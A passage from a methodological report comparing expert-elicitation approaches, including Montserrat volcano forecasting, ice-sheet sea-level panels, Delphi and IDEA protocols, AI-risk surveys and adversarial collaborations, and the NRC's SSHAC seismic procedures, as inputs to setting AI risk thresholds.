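Only 134 people, about 3% of the population, still lived inside the exclusion zone. Evacuating them would cut the chance of any death about 26-fold, but the chance of ten or more deaths only about fourfold, because the larger explosions could reach zone 3. The existing line at the Nantes River was therefore a good defence against dome collapses, and a line farther north would give some protection against rarer, more violent events. Baxter and colleagues left the authorities to decide how much risk was tolerable.

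They also called the work preliminary and advised officials to add a margin of safety. The scientists hadn't had time to review and correct the results. Willy Aspinall, who had guided the analysis with Gordon Woo, repeated the simulation with different random numbers. Across these runs, the death toll with a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded varied from about 90 to 165. The low end of that range just overlapped the results for a strictly enforced exclusion zone, but not those for moving everyone farther north.

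Officials could apply these findings to an existing map. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Definition Of Boundary Limits and Volcanic Risk Map for Soufriere Hills Volcano* (1997) divided the island into three zones. Only people doing scientific monitoring or national security work could enter the exclusion zone. Residents of the central zone had to have hard hats, dust masks and a quick way out at any hour. The northern zone was open to homes and businesses.

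### Seventeen years of forecasts

The British government kept the arrangement going. A Risk Assessment Panel updated the estimates whenever the volcano's activity changed significantly. In 2003 a Scientific Advisory Committee replaced the panel, usually meeting every six months. The observatory monitored the volcano from day to day and supplied the data. The committee's members used the classical model to estimate probabilities for some 10 to 30 scenarios, typically over the next 12 months, and put them through a simulation like the one from 1997. They kept the method the same so that a change in the estimated risk would reflect a change in the volcano. They published their reports within a few weeks.

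Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of the scenario probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which for a single forecast is

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{(p-x)^2}{(b-x)^2}$$

where *p* is the experts' probability, *b* is the probability from an uninformed baseline, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive score means that the experts did better than the baseline. Of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for saving lives, 83% had positive scores. No hazard surprised the scientists, and none was larger or more intense than their scenarios allowed for.

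This is better evidence than most uses of expert elicitation can offer, but an uninformed baseline is easy to beat. If the baseline is 50%, an expert who gives an event a 40% chance gets a positive score whenever it doesn't happen, and most possible dangerous eruptions don't happen in any given year. We also can't tell from this comparison whether equal weighting would have done as well.

The record is even less informative about the rarest events. In 1997 the scientists estimated a one in 500 chance, over six months, of an explosion with surges that would kill about 100 people. If that chance had stayed the same for 17 years, the probability of no such explosion would have been 93%. If the scientists had overestimated the danger tenfold, the probability would have been about 99%, so the absence of an explosion hardly helps to show whether their estimate was right or ten times too high.

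The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the publication of Aspinall and Wadge's review. Several later flows travelled farther towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people if officials hadn't updated the access restrictions. How much credit the committee deserves is hard to tell, because the observatory recommended most changes to the zones and officials never formally explained their reasoning to the committee. Few if any boundary decisions can be traced to specific committee advice, though most were consistent with the committee's estimates. Montserrat also never adopted a tolerable level of volcanic risk, so officials used the estimates without a fixed threshold.

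### Asking about ice sheets

Aspinall later applied the classical model to sea level with Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist. Computer models couldn't reliably predict how the ice sheets would respond to warming, so for *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), the two invited 26 leading experts to give their own estimates. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them again in 2012. They gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100.

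Only four calibration questions determined the weights, and Bamber and Aspinall acknowledged that more would have been better. Four questions are a very weak test, because an expert whose 90% ranges missed two of the four true answers, one above the range and one below, could still score 0.25 for statistical accuracy, well above the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

The weighted median for the combined rate in 2100 was 5.4 mm a year, with a 95th percentile of 17.6 mm. To get a total for the century, Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would rise in a straight line from the recent 0.9 mm a year. For the median, this gives an average of about 3.15 mm a year, which adds up to roughly 28 cm over 90 years. Their published total had a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm.

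Performance weighting clearly changed the group's answer to another question, whether recent ice loss reflected a long-term trend or natural variability. With equal weights, the group gave a long-term trend about a 60% chance in both surveys. With performance weights, it gave 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. In the 2010 survey, the choice of weights therefore determined which explanation seemed more likely. The performance-weighted answer also changed much more between surveys, perhaps because it depended so heavily on a few people's opinions.

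### The dispute over 84 centimetres

The main published criticism came from de Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*. They pointed out that Bamber and Aspinall had calculated the total rise by 2100 from the separate rates, without asking the experts for it. This meant choosing a curve to fit each set of three percentiles, assuming how the ice sheets' contributions were correlated, and assuming the straight-line increase. Using a curve that passed exactly through the weighted percentiles raised the 95th percentile from 84 to 117 cm, while another defensible curve lowered it to 70 cm.

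They also objected that the weighting concealed how much the experts disagreed. The high estimates for Antarctica depended heavily on a few people with extreme views who happened to have earned large weights. An alternative analysis that treated all the experts equally gave a median of 35 cm and a 95th percentile of 53 cm. To show the disagreement, they reported a range of 38 to 77 cm around the 95th percentile.

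In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that their critics had misunderstood the weights, which didn't depend on how expert the participants considered themselves. More importantly, they argued that the alternative analysis amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles, which tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. When they averaged percentiles in 33 professional studies, 18 of the results were inaccurate enough to reject at the usual 5% level. They defended their own curve, which their software fitted without the extra assumption their critics had needed, but agreed that the choice of curve deserved another look.

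In *Response to commentary* (2016), the critics, de Vries and van de Wal, accepted that their method essentially averaged percentiles and regretted calling the result a "consensus distribution". They didn't dispute the classical model itself, but noted that only five of the 13 experts had any appreciable weight and that they couldn't reproduce even the equally weighted averages from the published tables. They also repeated that the experts had never given a figure for the total.

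The reply is convincing about the 53 cm estimate. The critics changed both the weights and the way of combining the answers, so we can't tell from that figure what equal weighting would have produced. Averaging the experts' whole distributions would probably have given a wider range. But the criticism of the 84 cm estimate still stands, because testing the experts validates only the answers they gave, not assumptions that the analysts added afterwards.

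### The second ice-sheet panel

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) is based on the judgments of 22 experts who attended two-day workshops in Washington or near London. The organisers specified warming of either 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, to keep disagreement about the climate separate from disagreement about the ice. The experts discussed the questions, answered privately and saw preliminary results the next day, but few changed their answers.

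This time the experts also judged how the processes would vary together, which Bamber and Aspinall had mostly had to assume. For example, they judged how likely Greenland's meltwater runoff would be to exceed its 95th percentile if the amount of ice shed into the sea exceeded its own 95th percentile. The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but the same warming could drive both. Allowing for such connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

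| Study | Experts who answered | Experts with appreciable weight | Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13 | 5 | About 3.5 °C (the experts' own estimate) | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019, lower warming | 22 | 8 | 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019, higher warming | 22 | 8 | 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The 2013 totals start from 2010 and the 2019 totals from 2000, so the comparison is only approximate, but the 2019 panel's 95th percentile at 2 °C was about as high as the 2013 panel's at 3.5 °C. The experts were less certain after six more years of research, probably in part because researchers had identified new ways for ice to collapse. They also remained divided about why West Antarctica was losing ice. Seven of the 22 thought the cause was largely natural variability, seven put more weight on outside causes such as warming, and eight weighted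 the two equally.

Six American and two European experts scored above the accuracy cut-off of 0.01. Bamber and colleagues chose this cut-off partly to keep both workshops represented. The best-scoring cut-off would have narrowed the 90% range moderately, and giving the same eight experts equal weight would have widened it. The weighted 95th percentile at 5 °C was 2.38 m once other sources of sea-level rise were included, and the researchers concluded that planners should consider rises of more than 2 m.

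### Choosing between options and setting a number

The Montserrat scientists were better placed to learn than the ice-sheet experts. They met again every few months and regularly saw from the volcano's behaviour where they had been wrong. They advised the governments responsible for a single island, and those governments could move a boundary in response. The ice-sheet experts answered only once or twice, for coastal authorities all over the world, about a date when most of the experts will have retired.

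The decisions also differed in how accurate the estimates had to be. Suppose the Montserrat scientists had overestimated the chance of every eruption threefold. The true chance of a death within six months would have been about 4% rather than 11%, but enforcing the exclusion zone would still have reduced it about 26-fold. Officials could therefore still have chosen the right boundary for the zone. But an engineer deciding the height of a sea wall needs accurate absolute figures, because the right height depends on them.

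A risk threshold for AI is more like the sea wall, because the regulator has to know whether the risk is above or below a stated number. A technical choice like the one that moved the 95th percentile from 70 to 117 cm could decide which side the estimate falls on without any expert changing an answer. A standing panel on AI could still follow the Montserrat example by forecasting smaller harms over the next six or twelve months and checking the results. That would help its members learn, but a good record on common incidents would be weak evidence that their estimates of catastrophe were accurate. The volcanologists had the same difficulty with very large eruptions, and they could at least look at how 1,500 other volcanoes had behaved.

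## Seeking agreement through structured discussion

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has misread the question or hasn't seen an important piece of evidence. Weighting experts by their tested accuracy doesn't correct such mistakes, but discussion might. The Delphi method is the best-known way to organise that discussion. Experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, the organisers show everyone the group's answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds.

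Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament hardly changed anyone's mind about AI. Two later projects tried different formats. Twenty-two people who disagreed strongly argued about AI risk for eight weeks in 2023, and 272 experts took part in a Delphi study in 2025.

### Why discussion might help

In an ordinary meeting, people tend to defer to the most senior person, and someone who has publicly defended an estimate may be embarrassed to change it. Anonymity weakens both pressures. When nobody knows who gave which estimate, participants have to judge a famous scientist's answer by the reasons given for it.

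Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the 272 experts, that repeated rounds also reduce artificial disagreement, where experts differ only because some misunderstood a definition or hadn't thought the question through. This could matter a great deal for AI, where changing the definition of the harm can change the median estimate thirtyfold.

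A result that the whole panel helped to shape may also have more authority than one based on a single expert, as performance-weighted results often are. A company would find it harder to dismiss a figure that dozens of specialists had challenged and kept. But the figure deserves that authority only if the organisers invited a fair range of people and the discussion made the answer more accurate.

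### From atomic bombs to the IDEA protocol

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, of the American research institute RAND, described the Delphi method in 1963. They had asked experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The estimates moved much closer together over successive rounds of questioning, but no such attack has happened, so nobody knows whether they became more accurate.

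Estimates can become more alike without the group becoming any more accurate. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 60, and the true value is 60. If *xᵢ* is expert *i*'s estimate, *x̄* is the average of all *N* estimates and *t* is the true value, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-t)^2=(\bar{x}-t)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual experts. The right side is the squared error of the group's average plus the spread between experts, which here is 900 + 467 = 1,367. Suppose each expert sees the group's average of 30 and moves halfway towards it, to 20, 25 and 45. The spread falls to 117 and the average squared error of the individuals to 1,017, so the experts are more accurate on average. But the group's average is still 30, and the one expert who was right has moved away from the truth. Discussion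 helps the group only if it moves the average towards the truth, for example because badly informed experts change their answers more than well-informed ones.

There is some evidence that structured discussion improves expert estimates, mainly from work on the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi procedure first developed to help the Australian government with biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, cite results showing that adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi process made its estimates more accurate. The protocol's own developers produced those results in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011. The results are encouraging for short-range questions but are weak evidence about AI forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

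IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first research the questions and answer them privately. They may consult anyone except one another. To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence of 50% to 100% that the range contains the true value. Experts give the extremes first so that their best guess doesn't limit the values they consider.

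Because people choose different levels of confidence, the analyst stretches or shrinks every range to a common level before showing the answers to the group. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level, the new limits are

$$L'=B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C},\qquad U'=B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

For example, if an expert's best guess is 20 and they are 60% confident that the true value lies between 10 and 40, their range is widened to 5 to 50 to represent 90% confidence. Experts who think the new range misrepresents their view can change it in the second round. For a yes-or-no event, such as an AI catastrophe, experts give only a lowest, highest and best probability, because people struggle to say how confident they are in a probability.

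In the discussion, experts appear under codenames, and a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The organisers hold back background material until this point because people tend to anchor on the first figures they see. The experts then make a second private estimate. Hemming and colleagues say the aim is to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and that the group doesn't have to reach a consensus. They recommend 10 to 20 participants, because groups gain little accuracy beyond about 6 to 12.

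The last step is less convincing because analysts usually average the experts' lowest, best and highest values, which is close to the averaging of percentiles that Cooke and others found to be inaccurate. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the simple average for now because it is quick and easy to understand. A regulator could keep the discussion and combine the answers differently, but would have to ask for more than three or four numbers, since the basic protocol doesn't produce a full probability distribution. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to model AI-assisted cyberattacks and fits distributions to the answers afterwards.

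### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

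For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
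| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, along with the comments and summaries of them.

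These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
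| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI pursuing its own goals. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five still did: the top three in the table, environmental harm and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%, even with mitigations.

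These categories overlap, so the figures shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, arguably belongs in both of the top two. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

The intervals in the table show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. The experts' individual answers varied much more. If about 100 people rated dangerous capabilities, an interval from 16.9% to 26.4% implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, so many answers must have been well under the average of 21.5% and some far above it. A few very high answers can raise an average considerably, so the median, which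 is the measure the 2022 tournament reported, was probably lower here.

### Agreement on responsibility but not on catastrophe

The experts agreed more readily about how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They rated seven groups, such as AI users, developers and regulators, from 1 to 5 on both questions. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself, though their supplement gives the second figure as 50%. The experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They generally considered users and the public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible.

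Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to the severity of harm because the usual rules suit a single rating, and each expert had spread probabilities over five levels. That is a fair reason not to use the same rule, but they could have written another, such as requiring most experts' probabilities of catastrophe to fall within a factor of three of the median. As a result, the study did not test whether experts agreed on the probability of catastrophe, which matters most for a risk threshold.

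It probably would have failed such a test. The experts' expected levels of harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues note that they disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals, than about risks like cybercrime, where experts can start from past losses.

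We can't tell whether the discussion narrowed these differences, because the report and its supplement give the final ratings without comparing them with those from earlier rounds. The researchers have made their data public, so someone else could make the comparison. The surveys also came with each participant's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

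Some artificial disagreement remained. After reading other people's comments on AI that works less well for some groups, one expert asked whether the survey covered all the harm from such a system or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some patients and so makes them less likely to receive transplants. Dozens or hundreds of them might die each year as a result, but they might do no better under the realistic alternative, an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover. Feedback can expose an ambiguity like this, but the organisers have to rewrite the question to remove it.

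### Who answered and what they counted

The people who answered may have been unusually worried about AI. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for 826 invitees, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may take the risk more seriously than their colleagues, and those who choose to specialise in a particular risk may be especially concerned about it. Both effects would probably raise the estimates, but we don't know by how much.

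The lenient definition of catastrophe probably does more to explain the high figures. The 2022 tournament, whose medians for 2030 were 0.35% or lower, required about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study required only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a non-financial harm such as a total surveillance state. Its scale describes the financial level as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Equating that loss with a million deaths also values each life at $100,000, far less than regulators in rich countries normally use.

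Losses could reach the catastrophic level without any single disaster. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years. Such losses may harm society seriously, but they are different in kind from a pandemic that kills a million people, and the published averages don't separate the two. A regulator therefore shouldn't compare the 21.5% with a threshold for mass deaths.

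Saeri and colleagues suggest that their estimates agree with those on forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. Agreement this loose is only modest support for figures that might be compared with a threshold.

### Eight weeks with sceptics and worried experts

A small group focused on one question has a better chance of resolving a disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

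The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

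The exercise was more personal than a Delphi study. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. Participants also argued on an online forum, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with outside specialists in AI risk. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

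| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The discussion explains little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the three thought regulation had become more likely. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. The organisers had also picked people with strong views, so a slight drift towards the middle would be unsurprising even without the discussion.

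Experts often keep their beliefs after structured discussion, but not always. In a survey for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the persistent gap, the first being that the two sides hadn't understood each other. They asked all participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case largely matched what the other group had written. Sceptics could explain why making an AI share human goals might be difficult, and concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. This is decent evidence against a simple misunderstanding, though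 the researchers acknowledge that people can repeat an argument without grasping its force.

Another possibility was that they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and chose the most promising, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was for each question and how they would rate the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes.

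The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate its typical effect:

| | Chance that testers find these abilities | Current risk forecast | Forecast if they do | Forecast if they don't |
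|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of the odds to combine the two chances of a "yes" into one of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers preferred, the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

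If testers find the dangerous abilities, Yael becomes more worried while Blake barely reacts, so they end up further apart. They move closer only if testers find nothing, which makes Yael less worried. By Yael's own probabilities, the average estimate after testing is the same as the current one, 22.9 (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4). The expected gap shrinks only because the combined probability that testers find the abilities is lower than Yael's own.

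The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much any near-term question could be expected to change their views, however well the organisers chose it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since that alone would imply a risk above 0.1% today. The median sceptic would have gone up to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

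For the median person on either side, some popular topics made no difference, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Of all the near-term questions, this one would be expected to push the two sides furthest apart. Following people whose judgment has proved good may be reasonable, but it limits what a panel can achieve when its members trust different people.

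Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for the explanation that the groups disagreed about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for concerned participants. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics put the chance of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

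The difficulty of killing every last person explained less of the disagreement. When the question changed to whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. That gap is still large, though much smaller in relative terms than the one between 0.12% and 20%.

The two groups had different ideas about what counts as good evidence, and these lay behind their forecasts. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Further explanation of either position is unlikely to settle the dispute, but demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour, or years without any, might gradually do so.

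Some sceptics in the discussions wanted strong action despite their low forecasts. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were much too high. A regulator could use that agreement to justify safeguards, but still wouldn't know whether the risk exceeded a threshold of, say, 1%, which lies between the two groups' estimates.

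## Representing the whole range of expert opinion at nuclear plants

When experts still disagree widely after discussion, a regulator can treat their disagreement as part of the uncertainty and plan for all of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has taken this approach to earthquakes since the late 1990s. An engineer designing a plant needs to know how likely the ground is to shake harder than a given level. But large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and scientists don't fully understand what causes them there. The NRC wants a single probability distribution that covers every interpretation a scientist could defend, so it doesn't pick the best expert or wait for the experts to agree.

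Experts disagree even about questions that look simple. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of how violently the ground typically shakes 10 km from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake. Experts use different models to answer this question and get different numbers.

### Two studies of the same plants

In the 1980s, two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, meaning the yearly chance that shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. One team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, worked for the NRC. The other worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organisation.

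The Livermore team sent its experts written questionnaires, kept their answers anonymous and held no workshops. Five of the experts supplied ground-motion models, which predict the shaking at a site from an earthquake's size and distance. EPRI formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. It gave all the teams the same data and brought them together in workshops. EPRI's own analysts chose the ground-motion models.

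The results differed significantly at the 56 sites that both teams covered, according to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). Livermore's mean hazard estimates were systematically higher for shaking with a yearly chance between one in 10,000 and one in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a plant's earthquake risk. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) point out in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the medians were much closer.

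One Livermore ground-motion expert gave estimates well outside the range of the other four, which had a large effect on the mean. Suppose, for example, that four experts put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at one in 100,000, and the fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. Budnitz and colleagues warn that an equally weighted average can produce a figure that nobody, including the outlier, considers representative.

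Another cause was a technical choice about how often earthquakes of different sizes occur. Seismologists usually describe this with the formula

$$\log_{10}N(m)=a-bm$$

where *N(m)* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *m* or more. The values of *a* and *b* depend on each other, because both have to fit the same historical record. Suppose the record shows one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. The pair *a* = 2.6 and *b* = 0.9 fits this, and so does *a* = 3.4 and *b* = 1.1. The first pair predicts a magnitude 6 earthquake about every 630 years and the second about every 1,600 years. With equal weights, the average rate is one every 900 years.

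An analyst who treats *a* and *b* as unrelated will also combine *a* = 3.4 with *b* = 0.9. That pair implies a magnitude 6 earthquake every 100 years and about six times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the record shows. Averaging all four combinations gives one magnitude 6 earthquake every 325 years, nearly three times the correct rate. The NRC and the US Department of Energy found that leaving out such correlations contributed significantly to the gap between the two studies.

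The Livermore team later revised its treatment of ground motion, which largely dealt with the outlier, but its mean estimates stayed higher than EPRI's. In 1993, the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI therefore set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, with seven members and Robert Budnitz as chairman. Some sponsors wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the studies, but it decided to recommend a better method instead. Budnitz and colleagues say their most important conclusion is that such differences come from procedure rather than science. The outlier and the missing correlations support this conclusion. But they deliberately didn't trace the errors in either study, so their conclusion is an informed judgment, and they didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

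### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

Engineers call the procedure SSHAC, after the committee's initials. It separates several jobs that experts had often confused. A proponent argues for a particular model or theory. A resource expert explains a set of data, such as a map of local faults. An evaluator questions the proponents, considers all the competing models and decides how much weight each deserves. An integrator builds the final distribution and takes responsibility for it. In larger studies, a review panel follows the work throughout and checks the science and the procedure.

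The same person can be a proponent and an evaluator at different times, as long as everyone knows which role applies. In a study of earthquake hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, the organisers gave participants hats labelled with their roles.

The committee defined four levels of study, so that the effort could match the importance and difficulty of the question:

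| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reads the literature and weights the competing models |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts the scientists behind the models and data |
| 3 | A team of integrators questions proponents and resource experts in at least three workshops and builds one distribution |
| 4 | Several evaluators attend similar workshops and each builds a distribution, and a facilitator combines them |

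The NRC considers only Levels 3 and 4 suitable for deciding how much shaking a nuclear plant must withstand. Studies at every level are meant to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of technical interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the part of the distribution that holds most of the probability, and the range extends to the most extreme credible values.

Experts don't have to agree about the science to reach this goal. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus. Experts might all believe in the same value, all hold the same probability distribution, agree only that a certain distribution represents their panel, or agree only that it represents the whole technical community. The committee aimed for the last, which it thought was the easiest to achieve. In its workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use,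 but they gave remarkably similar answers when the committee asked them to spread weights over all the models.

The participants in the 2023 project on AI risk mostly acted as proponents, because the main question was what each of them believed. Evaluators would instead have judged how much weight each side's case deserved given all the evidence. The participants might have disagreed less about that, though ground-motion experts share far more data and theory than people who forecast AI catastrophes.

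The procedure also tries not to give an unusual view too much weight. Suppose one member of a five-person panel accepts only one model, which the other four reject. With equal weights, that model gets a fifth of the total. If the wider community has four more experts who all think like the majority, the model's fair share is only a ninth. The facilitator should first try to make equal weighting reasonable by choosing a balanced panel and giving everyone the same data. If an expert still won't consider other models, the facilitator may reduce that expert's weight.

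This gives one person, or a small team, a lot of power. The NRC recommends unequal weights only when an expert clearly refuses to act as an objective evaluator and attempts to fix the problem have failed. It also acknowledges that experts can feel less responsible for the result if they know their weight might be reduced. Reducing anyone's weight would be very hard to defend in a dispute as deep as the one over AI.

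The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed a November 1994 draft of the committee's report. Budnitz and colleagues found the comments especially helpful in identifying issues that needed more attention, and published the review with their report.

### From weighted branches to a hazard

Evaluators usually record their judgments in a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a question they can't settle, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. The weights at a fork add up to 100%. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the probability that the combination of answers on that path is right.

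Suppose evaluators want the yearly chance that shaking at a site exceeds a certain strength. They give ground-motion model A a weight of 80% and model B 20%. They are also uncertain about two parameters. Earthquakes might strike nearby once every 100 years or once every 50, with equal weights. The largest possible magnitude might be 6.5 (70%) or 7.5 (30%). According to model A, 0.1% of the earthquakes produce shaking above the chosen strength if the largest magnitude is 6.5, and 0.2% do if it is 7.5. Model B gives 1% and 4%. The hazard on each path is the rate of earthquakes multiplied by that percentage:

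| Model | Earthquakes nearby | Largest magnitude | Yearly chance | Weight | Running total |
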